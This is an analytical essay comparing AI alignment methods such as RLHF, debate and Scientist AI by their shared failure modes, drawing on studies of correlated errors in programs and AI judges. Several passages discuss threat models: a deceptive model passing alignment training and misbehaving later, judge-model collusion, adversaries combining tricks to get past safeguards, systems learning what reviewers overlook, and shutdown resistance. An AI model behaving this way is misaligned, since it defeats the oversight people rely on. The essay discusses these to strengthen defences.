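| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
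|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tax | holds | holds | holds | unclear | holds | fails | fails |
| Capability growth | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds |
| Early deception | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| Collusion | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds |
| Emergent misalignment | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
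| Hard evaluation | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Dangerous generalisation | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails |

RLHF withstands collusion because its feedback comes from people, whereas in RLAIF the judging model could cooperate with the model in training. Debate withstands early deception because, in theory, an honest debater can expose a dishonest one. Representation engineering probably withstands emergent misalignment because researchers have traced that problem to internal representations of "evil" personas, which the method could find and change. Scientist AI fails on the safety tax because it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so decision-makers would be tempted to use something else.

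Dung and Mai sort the methods into three categories based on these verdicts. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and share nearly all their failure modes. Scientist AI and amplification are expensive but avoid most of those failures. Debate and representation engineering cost a moderate amount, and each largely works where the other fails. Only Scientist AI still works under dangerous generalisation. They conclude that the risk of catastrophe is much higher than it may seem if developers rely on the cheap methods alone, and base their research priorities on this.

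### Scoring the classifications

The scores below are a new calculation from Dung and Mai's table, because they did not test whether any classification predicts their verdicts. A pair's score is the share of conditions on which the two methods' verdicts match, counting only conditions where both have a clear verdict. RLHF and RLAIF match on six of seven, differing only on collusion. The average over all 21 pairs is 0.46, and a useful classification should group methods that match more often than that.

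A match can also mean that both methods hold, which is no problem for a developer stacking them. The last column therefore gives the average number of conditions under which both fail, leaving out unclear verdicts.

| Grouping | Pairs within groups | Average match | Conditions under which both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (every pair) | 21 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| By purpose: RLHF and RLAIF; weak-to-strong, debate and amplification | 4 | 0.54 | 3.0 |
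| By origin: RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong; debate and amplification | 4 | 0.76 | 4.3 |
| By origin, leaving out weak-to-strong | 2 | 0.60 | 3.0 |

Grouping by purpose, using Dung and Mai's headings, does only slightly better than no grouping. Two of their headings contain only one method each, so they supply no pairs. Grouping by origin does much better on both measures, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the family made up of RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation. These methods share a training pipeline and have an average match of 0.90.

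Lineage predicts shared failures poorly for debate and amplification. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both 2018 papers, and debate's designers considered it a form of amplification, yet the two methods match on only two of six conditions. Scientist AI and amplification match on four of five, though they are not closely related. In both designs, a system would not get most of its abilities from ordinary pretraining, which is why Dung and Mai expect both to avoid emergent misalignment. A biologist would call this similarity convergence, but the two methods mostly share strengths. The safety tax is the only condition under which both clearly fail.

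The groupings by purpose and by origin differ only in where they put weak-to-strong generalisation. Without it, both consist of the same pair of feedback methods and the same pair of oversight methods. The apparent advantage of lineage therefore depends on the ancestry of a single method, which is debatable. Dung and Mai describe weak-to-strong generalisation as a standard approach to learning from feedback in which the supervisor happens to be weaker than the model, which supports grouping it with RLHF. But it uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning on labels and needs no reward model, and its designers were working on the problem that debate and amplification also address.

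A single well-chosen feature predicts shared failures about as well as lineage does. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate all depend on someone judging answers, and according to Dung and Mai the other three methods don't. Pairs of methods that both depend on this or both don't have an average match of 0.77, compared with 0.23 for mixed pairs. This result is partly circular because the "hard evaluation" row is almost a restatement of the feature, but the gap is still large without that row, at 0.73 versus 0.27.

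There is some reason to doubt that result too, because seven methods can be divided into two groups in 63 ways, and anyone who looks at the table first can choose one that fits the results. Dependence on a judge is at least a plausible cause of failure, but a fair test would need methods that nobody had scored when the feature was chosen.

### Limits of the scores

Part of the strong agreement among RLHF and its relatives comes from how Dung and Mai reached their verdicts. They justify five of RLAIF's seven verdicts by comparing it with RLHF, and four of the seven for weak-to-strong generalisation by comparing it with RLHF or RLAIF. Without these verdicts, RLHF matches RLAIF on one of the two remaining conditions, and weak-to-strong generalisation on two of three. The comparisons are reasonable, but they depend on the assumption that similar methods fail alike, so the resulting verdicts can't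 be evidence for it.

Two methods can also get the same verdict for different reasons. RLHF fails under capability growth because people can't judge work far beyond their own ability. RLAIF fails because a sudden jump might leave the judging model much weaker than the model it judges. If capabilities rose slowly to a very high level, RLHF could fail while RLAIF kept working, but the table would still list capability growth as a failure mode they share.

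The paper also contradicts itself in places, in both the preprint and the published version. According to the text, amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as holding up against both. The text lists capability growth as a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table marks it "unclear". Using the text's ratings for these two methods raises the average for all pairs to 0.50 and for the grouping by purpose to 0.61. The grouping by origin stays at 0.76 and its RLHF family at 0.90, but Scientist AI and amplification now match on only three of six conditions. The discussion also says that representation engineering is prone only to early deception, although both the table and the detailed argument include dangerous generalisation as well.

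The pipeline shared by RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation is a feature of these methods as well as something they may have inherited. Someone using a feature table could pick out exactly these three by selecting methods that act on a pretrained model and depend on a judge. Both criteria are needed because representation engineering also acts on a pretrained model, and adding it to the group lowers the average match from 0.90 to 0.69. Lineage has some advantage here because it separates representation engineering from the group without anyone having to think of the second criterion.

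Dung and Mai chose general failure modes because failures that cut across families are more dangerous for defence in depth. This choice probably understates how well lineage predicts shared failures, since close relatives are most likely to share the specific failures that were left out. For example, RLHF and DPO share over-optimisation, but over-optimisation is not among the seven conditions, and DPO is not among the seven methods.

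### An adversary that looks for the overlap

A more basic objection came from a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where the online magazine Foom had posted its article about the paper. The commenter argued that nuclear engineering is the wrong model for AI safety because a reactor does not try to defeat its safeguards. They said an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures coincide, so it doesn't matter whether the failures would otherwise be correlated. The article's author accepted the criticism.

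The objection is right that multiplying failure rates isn't enough to judge protection against an adversary. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful requests, independently, so both miss one in 10,000. That is good protection against accidents, but an adversary that can make 10,000 random attempts has a 63% chance of getting through, and one that learns from its failures will need fewer attempts. It might also combine a trick that fools the first safeguard with another that fools the second.

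Whether two safeguards share failures still matters against an adversary. With one of these safeguards, an adversary has a 63% chance of getting past it within 100 random attempts. The second safeguard makes the search a hundred times longer, which gives developers more opportunities to notice it. The second would add nothing if both always missed the same requests, and the search would never succeed if no request could get past both. Against an adversary, whether any such requests exist and how hard they are to find matter more than how often a random request gets past both.

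Dung and Mai treat two kinds of adversarial behaviour, early deception and collusion, as two of seven separate conditions. But a deceptive model could bring about some of the others, for example by doing well in alignment training and saving its bad behaviour for new situations. Classifying methods by features or by lineage doesn't account for a model that can choose the conditions it operates under.

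### Programs that share no ancestor

Software engineers have tested independence by experiment. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and accepts the majority answer. The technique's advocates assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program passed 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

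Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed.

One pair of programs shows how strong the overlap could be. In the million tests, a program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 936 times. The Californian program failed all 323 tests that the Virginian one failed. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed the same test even once.

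The students had not copied these faults from one another. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders as seen from a given point. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

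This is evidence against lineage as a predictor. A family tree of the 27 programs would show 27 separate origins, and anyone who inferred that the programs would fail independently would have underestimated the joint failures tenfold. A defender of lineage could reply that the programs were related because the students may have taken similar courses and had access to the same textbooks. But if a common education counts as common ancestry, nearly all alignment researchers' methods are related, and a family tree no longer distinguishes between them.

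A feature table might have predicted the shared failures better, but only if it recorded that the programs dealt with the same difficult geometry in the same wrong way. The students evidently didn't know that when they submitted them.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Theirs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, far fewer than most real-time systems. Some supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

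*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake again involved geometry. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

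Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Voting did not help on inputs that many programs got wrong, and some trios still failed 419 times.

### Does kinship between models predict shared errors?

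AI-written programs and AI judges give a better test of lineage than the students' programs, because researchers can compare models from one family or developer with models from several.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, and then what share of that improvement the vote achieved. The share was 24% with five programs from the same model and 44% with five from a mixture of models. Mixing programming languages helped less, raising the share from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompt styles hardly helped.

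*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling data for online shops, reports the correlation between the errors of 21 AI judges. The correlation is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for judges that choose the better of two answers. Their judges included three Gemini models from Google and three leading models from other developers (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5).

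The table compares these results with the repeat of the missile experiment. Higher numbers mean more dependence in every row.

| Test | Measure | Related models | Unrelated or mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written missile programs | pairs of failing programs that failed on exactly the same inputs | 65% (same coding tool) | 55% |
| AI-written contest programs | share of voting's possible benefit lost, with five programs | 76% (same model) | 56% |
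| Judges for online shops | error correlation | 0.53 (same family) | 0.34 |
| Leading judges comparing answers | error correlation | 0.40 (same developer) | 0.42 |

In three of the four rows, related models share more errors than unrelated ones, though unrelated models also share many. In the last row, kinship makes no difference. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges built from five smaller models. Before seeing the data, they predicted that errors would be more strongly correlated within a model family than between families. The correlation was 0.19 higher within families on one set of questions but 0.08 lower on another. Lineage apparently helps predict shared errors on some tasks but not others.

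Independent errors are in short supply even across families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli used a standard formula for how many independent judges would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation).

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy.

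The formula measures how reliable an average of votes is, so it doesn't give the chance that every safeguard fails. But the 51 questions are a direct count of total failures, and a developer who assumed that seven families meant seven independent opinions would not have expected them.

### Capable models make similar mistakes

Something other than kinship must be making unrelated models fail together, and one candidate is capability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

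They then estimated how many percentage points each factor added to the agreement. The table gives these estimates. The last row adds three of them, for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Factor | 71-model leaderboard | 349-model leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Same basic architecture | not estimated | 7.6 |
| Both models more accurate than average | 13.5 | 5.0 |

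On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared company for predicting shared failures. On the larger one, a shared company and a shared architecture each matter more than accuracy. Kim and colleagues' results therefore support both sides to some extent, and which factor looks stronger depends on the collection of models.

Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two models. This overlap suggests copying, as shared mistakes in two manuscripts would. It does not prove a common source, but it shows how measured failures could reveal relationships missing from a published family tree.

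Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, removed the most obvious effect of kinship by comparing models only with those of other developers. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so the researchers used a score that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

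For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.43. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with others in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions did not seem to explain the trend.

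The leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.07 between leading models and much weaker open models. Adding five weak judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. A developer who went only by family names would have missed this, because adding a judge from a third leading company would have seemed the obvious way to get independent errors.

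Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. They suggest that weak models fall back on the same generic solutions while strong ones handle the details of a problem in their own ways. Capability, like lineage, therefore does not always predict shared failures.

It is also unclear whether capability is a cause. Leading developers may train on much of the same text, which would give their models something like a common ancestor that doesn't appear in any family tree. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by training three smaller models as judges with reinforcement learning. The correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153, so this kind of training alone probably doesn't explain the leading models' shared errors.

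### From models to alignment methods

These errors matter for alignment methods in which one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

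In RLAIF, a judge like this could reward the mistakes it shares with the model in training. The earlier result that reward models inherit preferences from their base models is a reason to check whether the judge and the model share a lineage, but a judge from another company could make the same mistakes. In weak-to-strong generalisation, across 12 pairs of models, the strong model gained more from its weak supervisor on tasks where the two made less similar mistakes.

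The errors that models share are only indirect evidence about alignment methods, because most of these studies vary the model and none compares the main methods on the same model.

In a closer case that Goel and colleagues mention, researchers proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two methods act on a model in much the same way. Their stated purposes differ, so they would have counted as two separate safeguards in a feature table that listed purposes.

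Researchers could test both classifications directly on failures they can already produce. They could train copies of one base model with RLHF, RLAIF, DPO and other methods, run every copy on the same harmful requests, and record which requests each one mishandles. The calculation that Knight and Leveson used would show which pairs of copies fail together more often than expected from their individual failure rates. Before running the test, researchers could write down how each classification groups the methods, then see which groups fit the results. For pairs that fail together, the repair test described earlier would help show whether their failures have the same cause.

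## What the choice means for research taste

Training copies of one model with every alignment method and counting their joint failures would take a lot of time and computing power. Researchers have to choose what to work on before they have such results, and they call skill at choosing "research taste". In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, describes taste as the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them. He thinks it is probably harder to develop than technique, by which he means execution, such as a chemist's handling of pipettes or a programmer's handling of large computer systems. Some researchers use "taste" more broadly, for the judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd results to follow up.

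How a researcher classifies methods can affect these decisions. Someone who sees DPO as RLHF with a part removed will look for different problems in it than someone who sees it as one cell in a table of loss functions.

### How researchers measure taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark measures the last two with eight AI research tasks, in areas such as curating training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent carries them out and reports back. The coding agent is the same in every run, which keeps programming skill mostly out of the score. Each run gets 40 hours on one high-end chip.

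Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a given score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs.

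That is a strong result for choosing experiments within a task, but we can infer little from it about choosing a lineage, because the tasks fix the problem and supply a clear score to improve. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule, so models had to devise their own measure of progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

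They also had an AI model sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. A submission was "tuned" if it followed an existing recipe, "composed" if it combined known parts in a new way, "modified" if it changed the structure of a known part, and "invented" if it contained a part that was new to the literature. None was invented. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5 were composed, and the human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. On tasks like these, good taste seems to be largely about choosing which known parts to combine.

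Models do worse when they have to choose between problems. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' proposals with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models' judgement of AI safety proposals directly, using 92 pairs in which experienced researchers clearly preferred one proposal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. *TastyBench* instead asks models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed measure.

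### What each classification trains people to notice

A researcher who studies a feature table learns to spot combinations that nobody has tried. Researchers found the new clustering method that filled an empty cell in the table of representation-learning methods this way, as well as the combined variant of DPO that outperformed its components. This approach works well when parts can be swapped freely and a test takes days. But a cell can be empty because several people tried the combination and never published the failure. A new combination will also depend on any assumption that all its parts share.

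A family tree is better for finding such assumptions, because a researcher can check what none of a method's relatives changed. RLHF's descendants have changed the judge, the reward model and the form of the score, but they all still depend on a judge telling good answers from bad ones by looking at them. A researcher who notices this can ask what happens when a bad answer looks exactly like a good one, and whether any method in another lineage avoids the problem.

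The tree also shows what designers dropped, such as averaging several reward networks, a technique that has since returned for AI judges. A feature table of current methods would probably have left out averaging while nobody was using it.

Questioning shared assumptions can waste time too, since related methods may share an assumption because it is true. Every descendant of RLHF relies on the assumption that small adjustments to a network's weights can change its behaviour, and nobody needs to question that again. The assumptions most worth questioning are those that nobody has tested and that several methods need in order to work.

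### The argument for unrelated bets

Suppose the current method fails 10% of the time, and a team can develop one backup. It could improve a related method until that method fails 5% of the time, but only in cases where the current method fails too. Or it could develop an unrelated method that fails 30% of the time, independently of the current one.

| Backup | Chance the backup fails | Chance both methods fail |
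|---|---|---|
| Improved relative | 5% | 5% |
| Unrelated method | 30% | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% |

The unrelated method gives more protection even though it fails six times as often. It would still be the better choice until its failure rate reached 50%.

Dung and Mai base their research priorities on this kind of reasoning. They would like publicly funded projects to pursue Scientist AI and amplification, which companies in a race are unlikely to fund. They find Scientist AI the more tractable of the two because it does not depend on human annotation and has no obvious ceiling on performance. They want the leading companies to find out whether debate can fit into standard training, with representation engineering as a further layer. They treat dangerous generalisation as a separate priority because nearly every method is prone to it. They also suggest keeping methods in reserve, such as a way to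 train agents that don't resist shutdown, in case such resistance becomes a major problem.

An older argument is about how independent a method is of the people who check it. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) use "human model" for anything in an AI system that has learned to predict or imitate people, including by predicting what they approve of. They point out that the usual versions of debate, amplification and several forms of reward learning all involve human models, and ask for more work on methods that don't.

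The main example is an AI system that designs a city's transit network. People review its designs on made-up data before trusting it with a real city. If the system has learned a lot about transit and little about people, a design that looks good to the reviewers probably is good. But if it has learned to predict approval, it may also have learned what reviewers overlook.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of the system's designs are good and the reviewers pass 90% of those. If they also pass 10% of the bad designs, the share of passed designs that are good is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system has learned what reviewers miss, so that 80% of its bad designs pass, the share falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. The reviewers are no less careful in the second case, but their approval is weak evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare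 such a system to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

A developer who trains a model on human preferences and then has people evaluate it is using related safeguards, even though one is a training method and the other is an audit. Most feature tables would list them separately.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective, a system that pursues the opposite of good puzzle-solving is less frightening than one that pursues the opposite of what people want. They noted that most existing work without human models was theoretical, and wanted practical engineering on problems such as secure containment and measuring side effects without relying on human judgement.

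They acknowledged that it is hard to specify a useful task without drawing on people's preferences, and that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. They also expected a system trained on human text to develop human models much more readily than one trained in an artificial world. Today's leading AI systems all learn from human text, so a developer can't avoid human models just by leaving out the preference judgements. The advice is now easier to follow for safeguards around a system, such as containment, than for the system itself.

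### The argument for staying with old lineages

One reply is that researchers know a lot about how old methods fail. They have measured over-optimisation in RLHF, traced sycophancy to its preference data, and found that some fixes for length bias overcorrect. By contrast, Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate and no state-of-the-art system trained with amplification, and Scientist AI is still mostly a design.

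People found many of RLHF's faults only because they used it heavily for years. A new method can have a short list of known faults simply because few people have looked for them, which affects any comparison of failure modes. Dung and Mai themselves call Scientist AI and amplification promising "on paper".

An unrelated method may not fail independently either. The students who wrote missile programs separately still made the same mistakes. In the example with two backups, suppose that some of the current method's failures have a hidden cause that also disables the unrelated backup, which otherwise fails 30% of the time. If that cause accounts for more than about 29% of the current method's failures, the improved relative is the better choice. At 29%, the current method and the unrelated backup both fail about 5% of the time (0.1 × (0.29 + 0.71 × 0.3)), the same rate as with the improved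 relative.

Diversity also has drawbacks. People who spend five years building a new lineage aren't fixing the one in use, and a new safeguard won't help if it is ready only after the dangerous system is. If the new method makes models less capable, companies may refuse to use it. It may also not combine with the old one. Debate and amplification, for example, don't fit easily into the RLHF pipeline. A field could therefore have many lineages that work well separately and still be unable to use them together on one model.

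This reply is convincing about what a company should deploy next month, when it needs methods whose faults it knows. It is weaker as advice about research, because a new method's faults stay unknown until someone studies it, and it is better to find them in small experiments than in a powerful system. The calculations also suggest that an early experiment should test the new method on cases that RLHF gets wrong, because it matters how often the new method fails when RLHF does. An average score on ordinary prompts would not measure this.

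An individual researcher's priorities can also reasonably differ from those of the field. Someone with years of experience in reward modelling may contribute most by repairing it, even if too many people in the field are doing so. A student with no such experience loses less by starting elsewhere.

### Schools of researchers

Students learn from supervisors and colleagues which problems are interesting and what counts as a convincing result, often without being told. They can practise by guessing how a supervisor will rate a list of ideas, then comparing their guesses with the actual ratings. This gives them feedback in minutes, while the outcome of a real project can take a year. But they are learning to reproduce the supervisor's judgement, including its mistakes. In Hull's account of science, a chain of teachers and students who pass on judgement this way is a lineage.

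Two methods may share an assumption because the same people designed them, even if neither paper builds on the other. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper on reward modelling and the 2018 papers on amplification and debate. In their original forms, all three methods rely on a person who can recognise good work when given enough help. But many people outside that group made the same assumption, so shared authorship may not be the reason.

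There is little direct evidence of schools in alignment. The Shallow Review described its earlier groupings as more "charisma-based", and different researchers dominated different clusters in the 2022 map of alignment articles. Both findings are consistent with schools, but neither shows that students inherited anything.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers indirect evidence from broader AI research. It gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same communities published in 2026. The models took up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely arrived at their concrete approaches, and they reached only 18% of the human level on matching ideas. Perhaps members of a community share an unwritten sense of what to try next. A more mundane explanation is that many of the 2026 papers were already under way in 2025,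 which gave the people involved a head start.

Safety researchers don't seem to share a single taste. Baig and colleagues had four researchers score each set of proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the people in the other pair only 53% of the time. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time among judgements made with strong confidence. Researchers could not have raised this agreement just by persuading their own partners, because it was measured between pairs. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

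A similar study could test for schools of taste by recording where each researcher trained. If people with the same supervisor agreed more often than people with different ones, even after discussion, that would suggest taste is inherited. The source of the proposals would also matter, because Baig and colleagues started largely from 93 human proposals in one Anthropic programme and had a Claude model write new ones on the same questions. A model that scored well might therefore have learned what appeals to researchers within one tradition.

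### Lineage as a source of ideas

Two of the projects that trace descent between methods also tested whether lineage helps AI systems propose research. Wu and colleagues gave a language model 100 research questions and varied only the background material. Their graph of methods supplied unsolved bottlenecks, recent directions of improvement, tradeoffs that earlier methods had accepted, and pairs of methods that nobody had connected. An automatic scorer rated the ideas from 1 to 10.

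| Background material | Novelty | Feasibility | Validity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.85 | 6.52 | 4.00 | 5.78 |
| Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers | 5.40 | 7.32 | 4.70 | 6.18 |
| Graph of methods | 6.37 | 7.21 | 6.26 | 7.20 |

The scorer uses the same graph, so these figures probably favour ideas that came from it. The blind comparisons are better evidence. Ten AI researchers preferred the graph-based ideas 88% of the time over ideas written with no background material, and 81% of the time over ideas written with an ordinary keyword search of the same papers. The second comparison shows that the graph's structure added something beyond the papers, but not that lineage was responsible, because looking for unconnected pairs of methods is much like looking for empty cells in a feature table.

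Zhou and colleagues had 14 AI systems write proposals for 30 research problems under three conditions: with the question alone, with unordered summaries of papers, and with an annotated lineage. Three AI judges scored each proposal from 0 to 100 on how well it built on the right predecessors, how much it differed from neighbouring work, and how viable it was. Compared with the question alone, the lineage raised the overall score, which is the average of the three, by a median of 4.4 points.

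According to Zhou and colleagues, the gain came from building on the right predecessors, while the scores for variation hardly changed. This is unsurprising, since the judges checked proposals against the same lineage that the systems had just read. The published figures also don't quite fit Zhou and colleagues' explanation. The weakest group of proposals scored 61.9 for building on predecessors. If its other two scores were within their reported ranges, its average should be at least 74.8, but the reported average is 69.2.

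The extra reading also narrowed the kinds of proposal. With only the question, the systems proposed modifying existing methods, moving them to new settings, or combining several. With either the summaries or the lineage, at least 97% of proposals were combinations. Lineage may therefore help a system continue a line of work, but there is no evidence here that it helps anyone start an unrelated one. Neither project tested whether the ideas worked.

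### An ancestry check on one recent method

A researcher can check a new method's ancestry by listing its parents and noting, for each one, what the new method kept, how the parent is known to fail, and whether the new method removes that failure. Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) is a good method to check this way because it is meant to teach research taste, a task that *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes as a problem of preference modelling and alignment.

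In RLCF, developers first train a judge on 700,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, each with one highly cited paper and one with few citations. They then use the judge as a reward model to train a second model to propose research ideas with high potential impact. RLCF's parents are RLHF, the language models that supplied the starting weights, and the practice of measuring papers by their citations.

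| Parent | What RLCF keeps | Known failure | Does RLCF remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | a reward model fitted to comparisons | over-optimisation | no |
| RLHF | human choices as the standard | people prefer answers that agree with them | in part |
| Citation counts | more citations mean a better idea | older papers and larger fields collect more | largely, by matching the pairs |
| Citation counts | more citations mean a better idea | fame and fashion attract citations | no |
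| Language models | the starting weights | reward models inherit preferences from them | no |

The entry is "in part" because the citations could still reflect a preference for agreement. The researchers who cited these papers never saw the model's proposals, so the model could not have flattered them. But scientists often cite work because it supports their own, as Hull observed.

The judge outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and it generalised to papers from later years than those it trained on. This is good evidence that it learned more than the fashions of one period. It doesn't test for over-optimisation, because the people who wrote the papers were not trying to score well with the judge. Researchers could test for that by taking ideas from several stages of the second model's training and asking experts to rate them without knowing the stage. If the judge's scores kept rising while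 the experts' ratings fell, RLCF would have inherited the problem. To test the last row, researchers could train two judges from different base models on the same pairs, as Christian and colleagues did with reward models.

Citations could also work against unrelated bets. A paper that starts a new lineage has few people to cite it at first, while a modest improvement to a popular method has a large audience. A judge trained on citations will probably prefer the improvement, even when both papers are in the same field.

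RLCF also makes it harder to remove an inherited assumption, that preferences can be represented by a single score. Nash learning can handle preference cycles that RLHF's reward model can't represent, because it works directly from comparisons. But RLCF's comparisons can never form a cycle, however much the citing researchers disagree, because each paper has only one citation count. Replacing the reward model with Nash learning would not recover that disagreement, because the citation counts have already combined the researchers' choices into totals.
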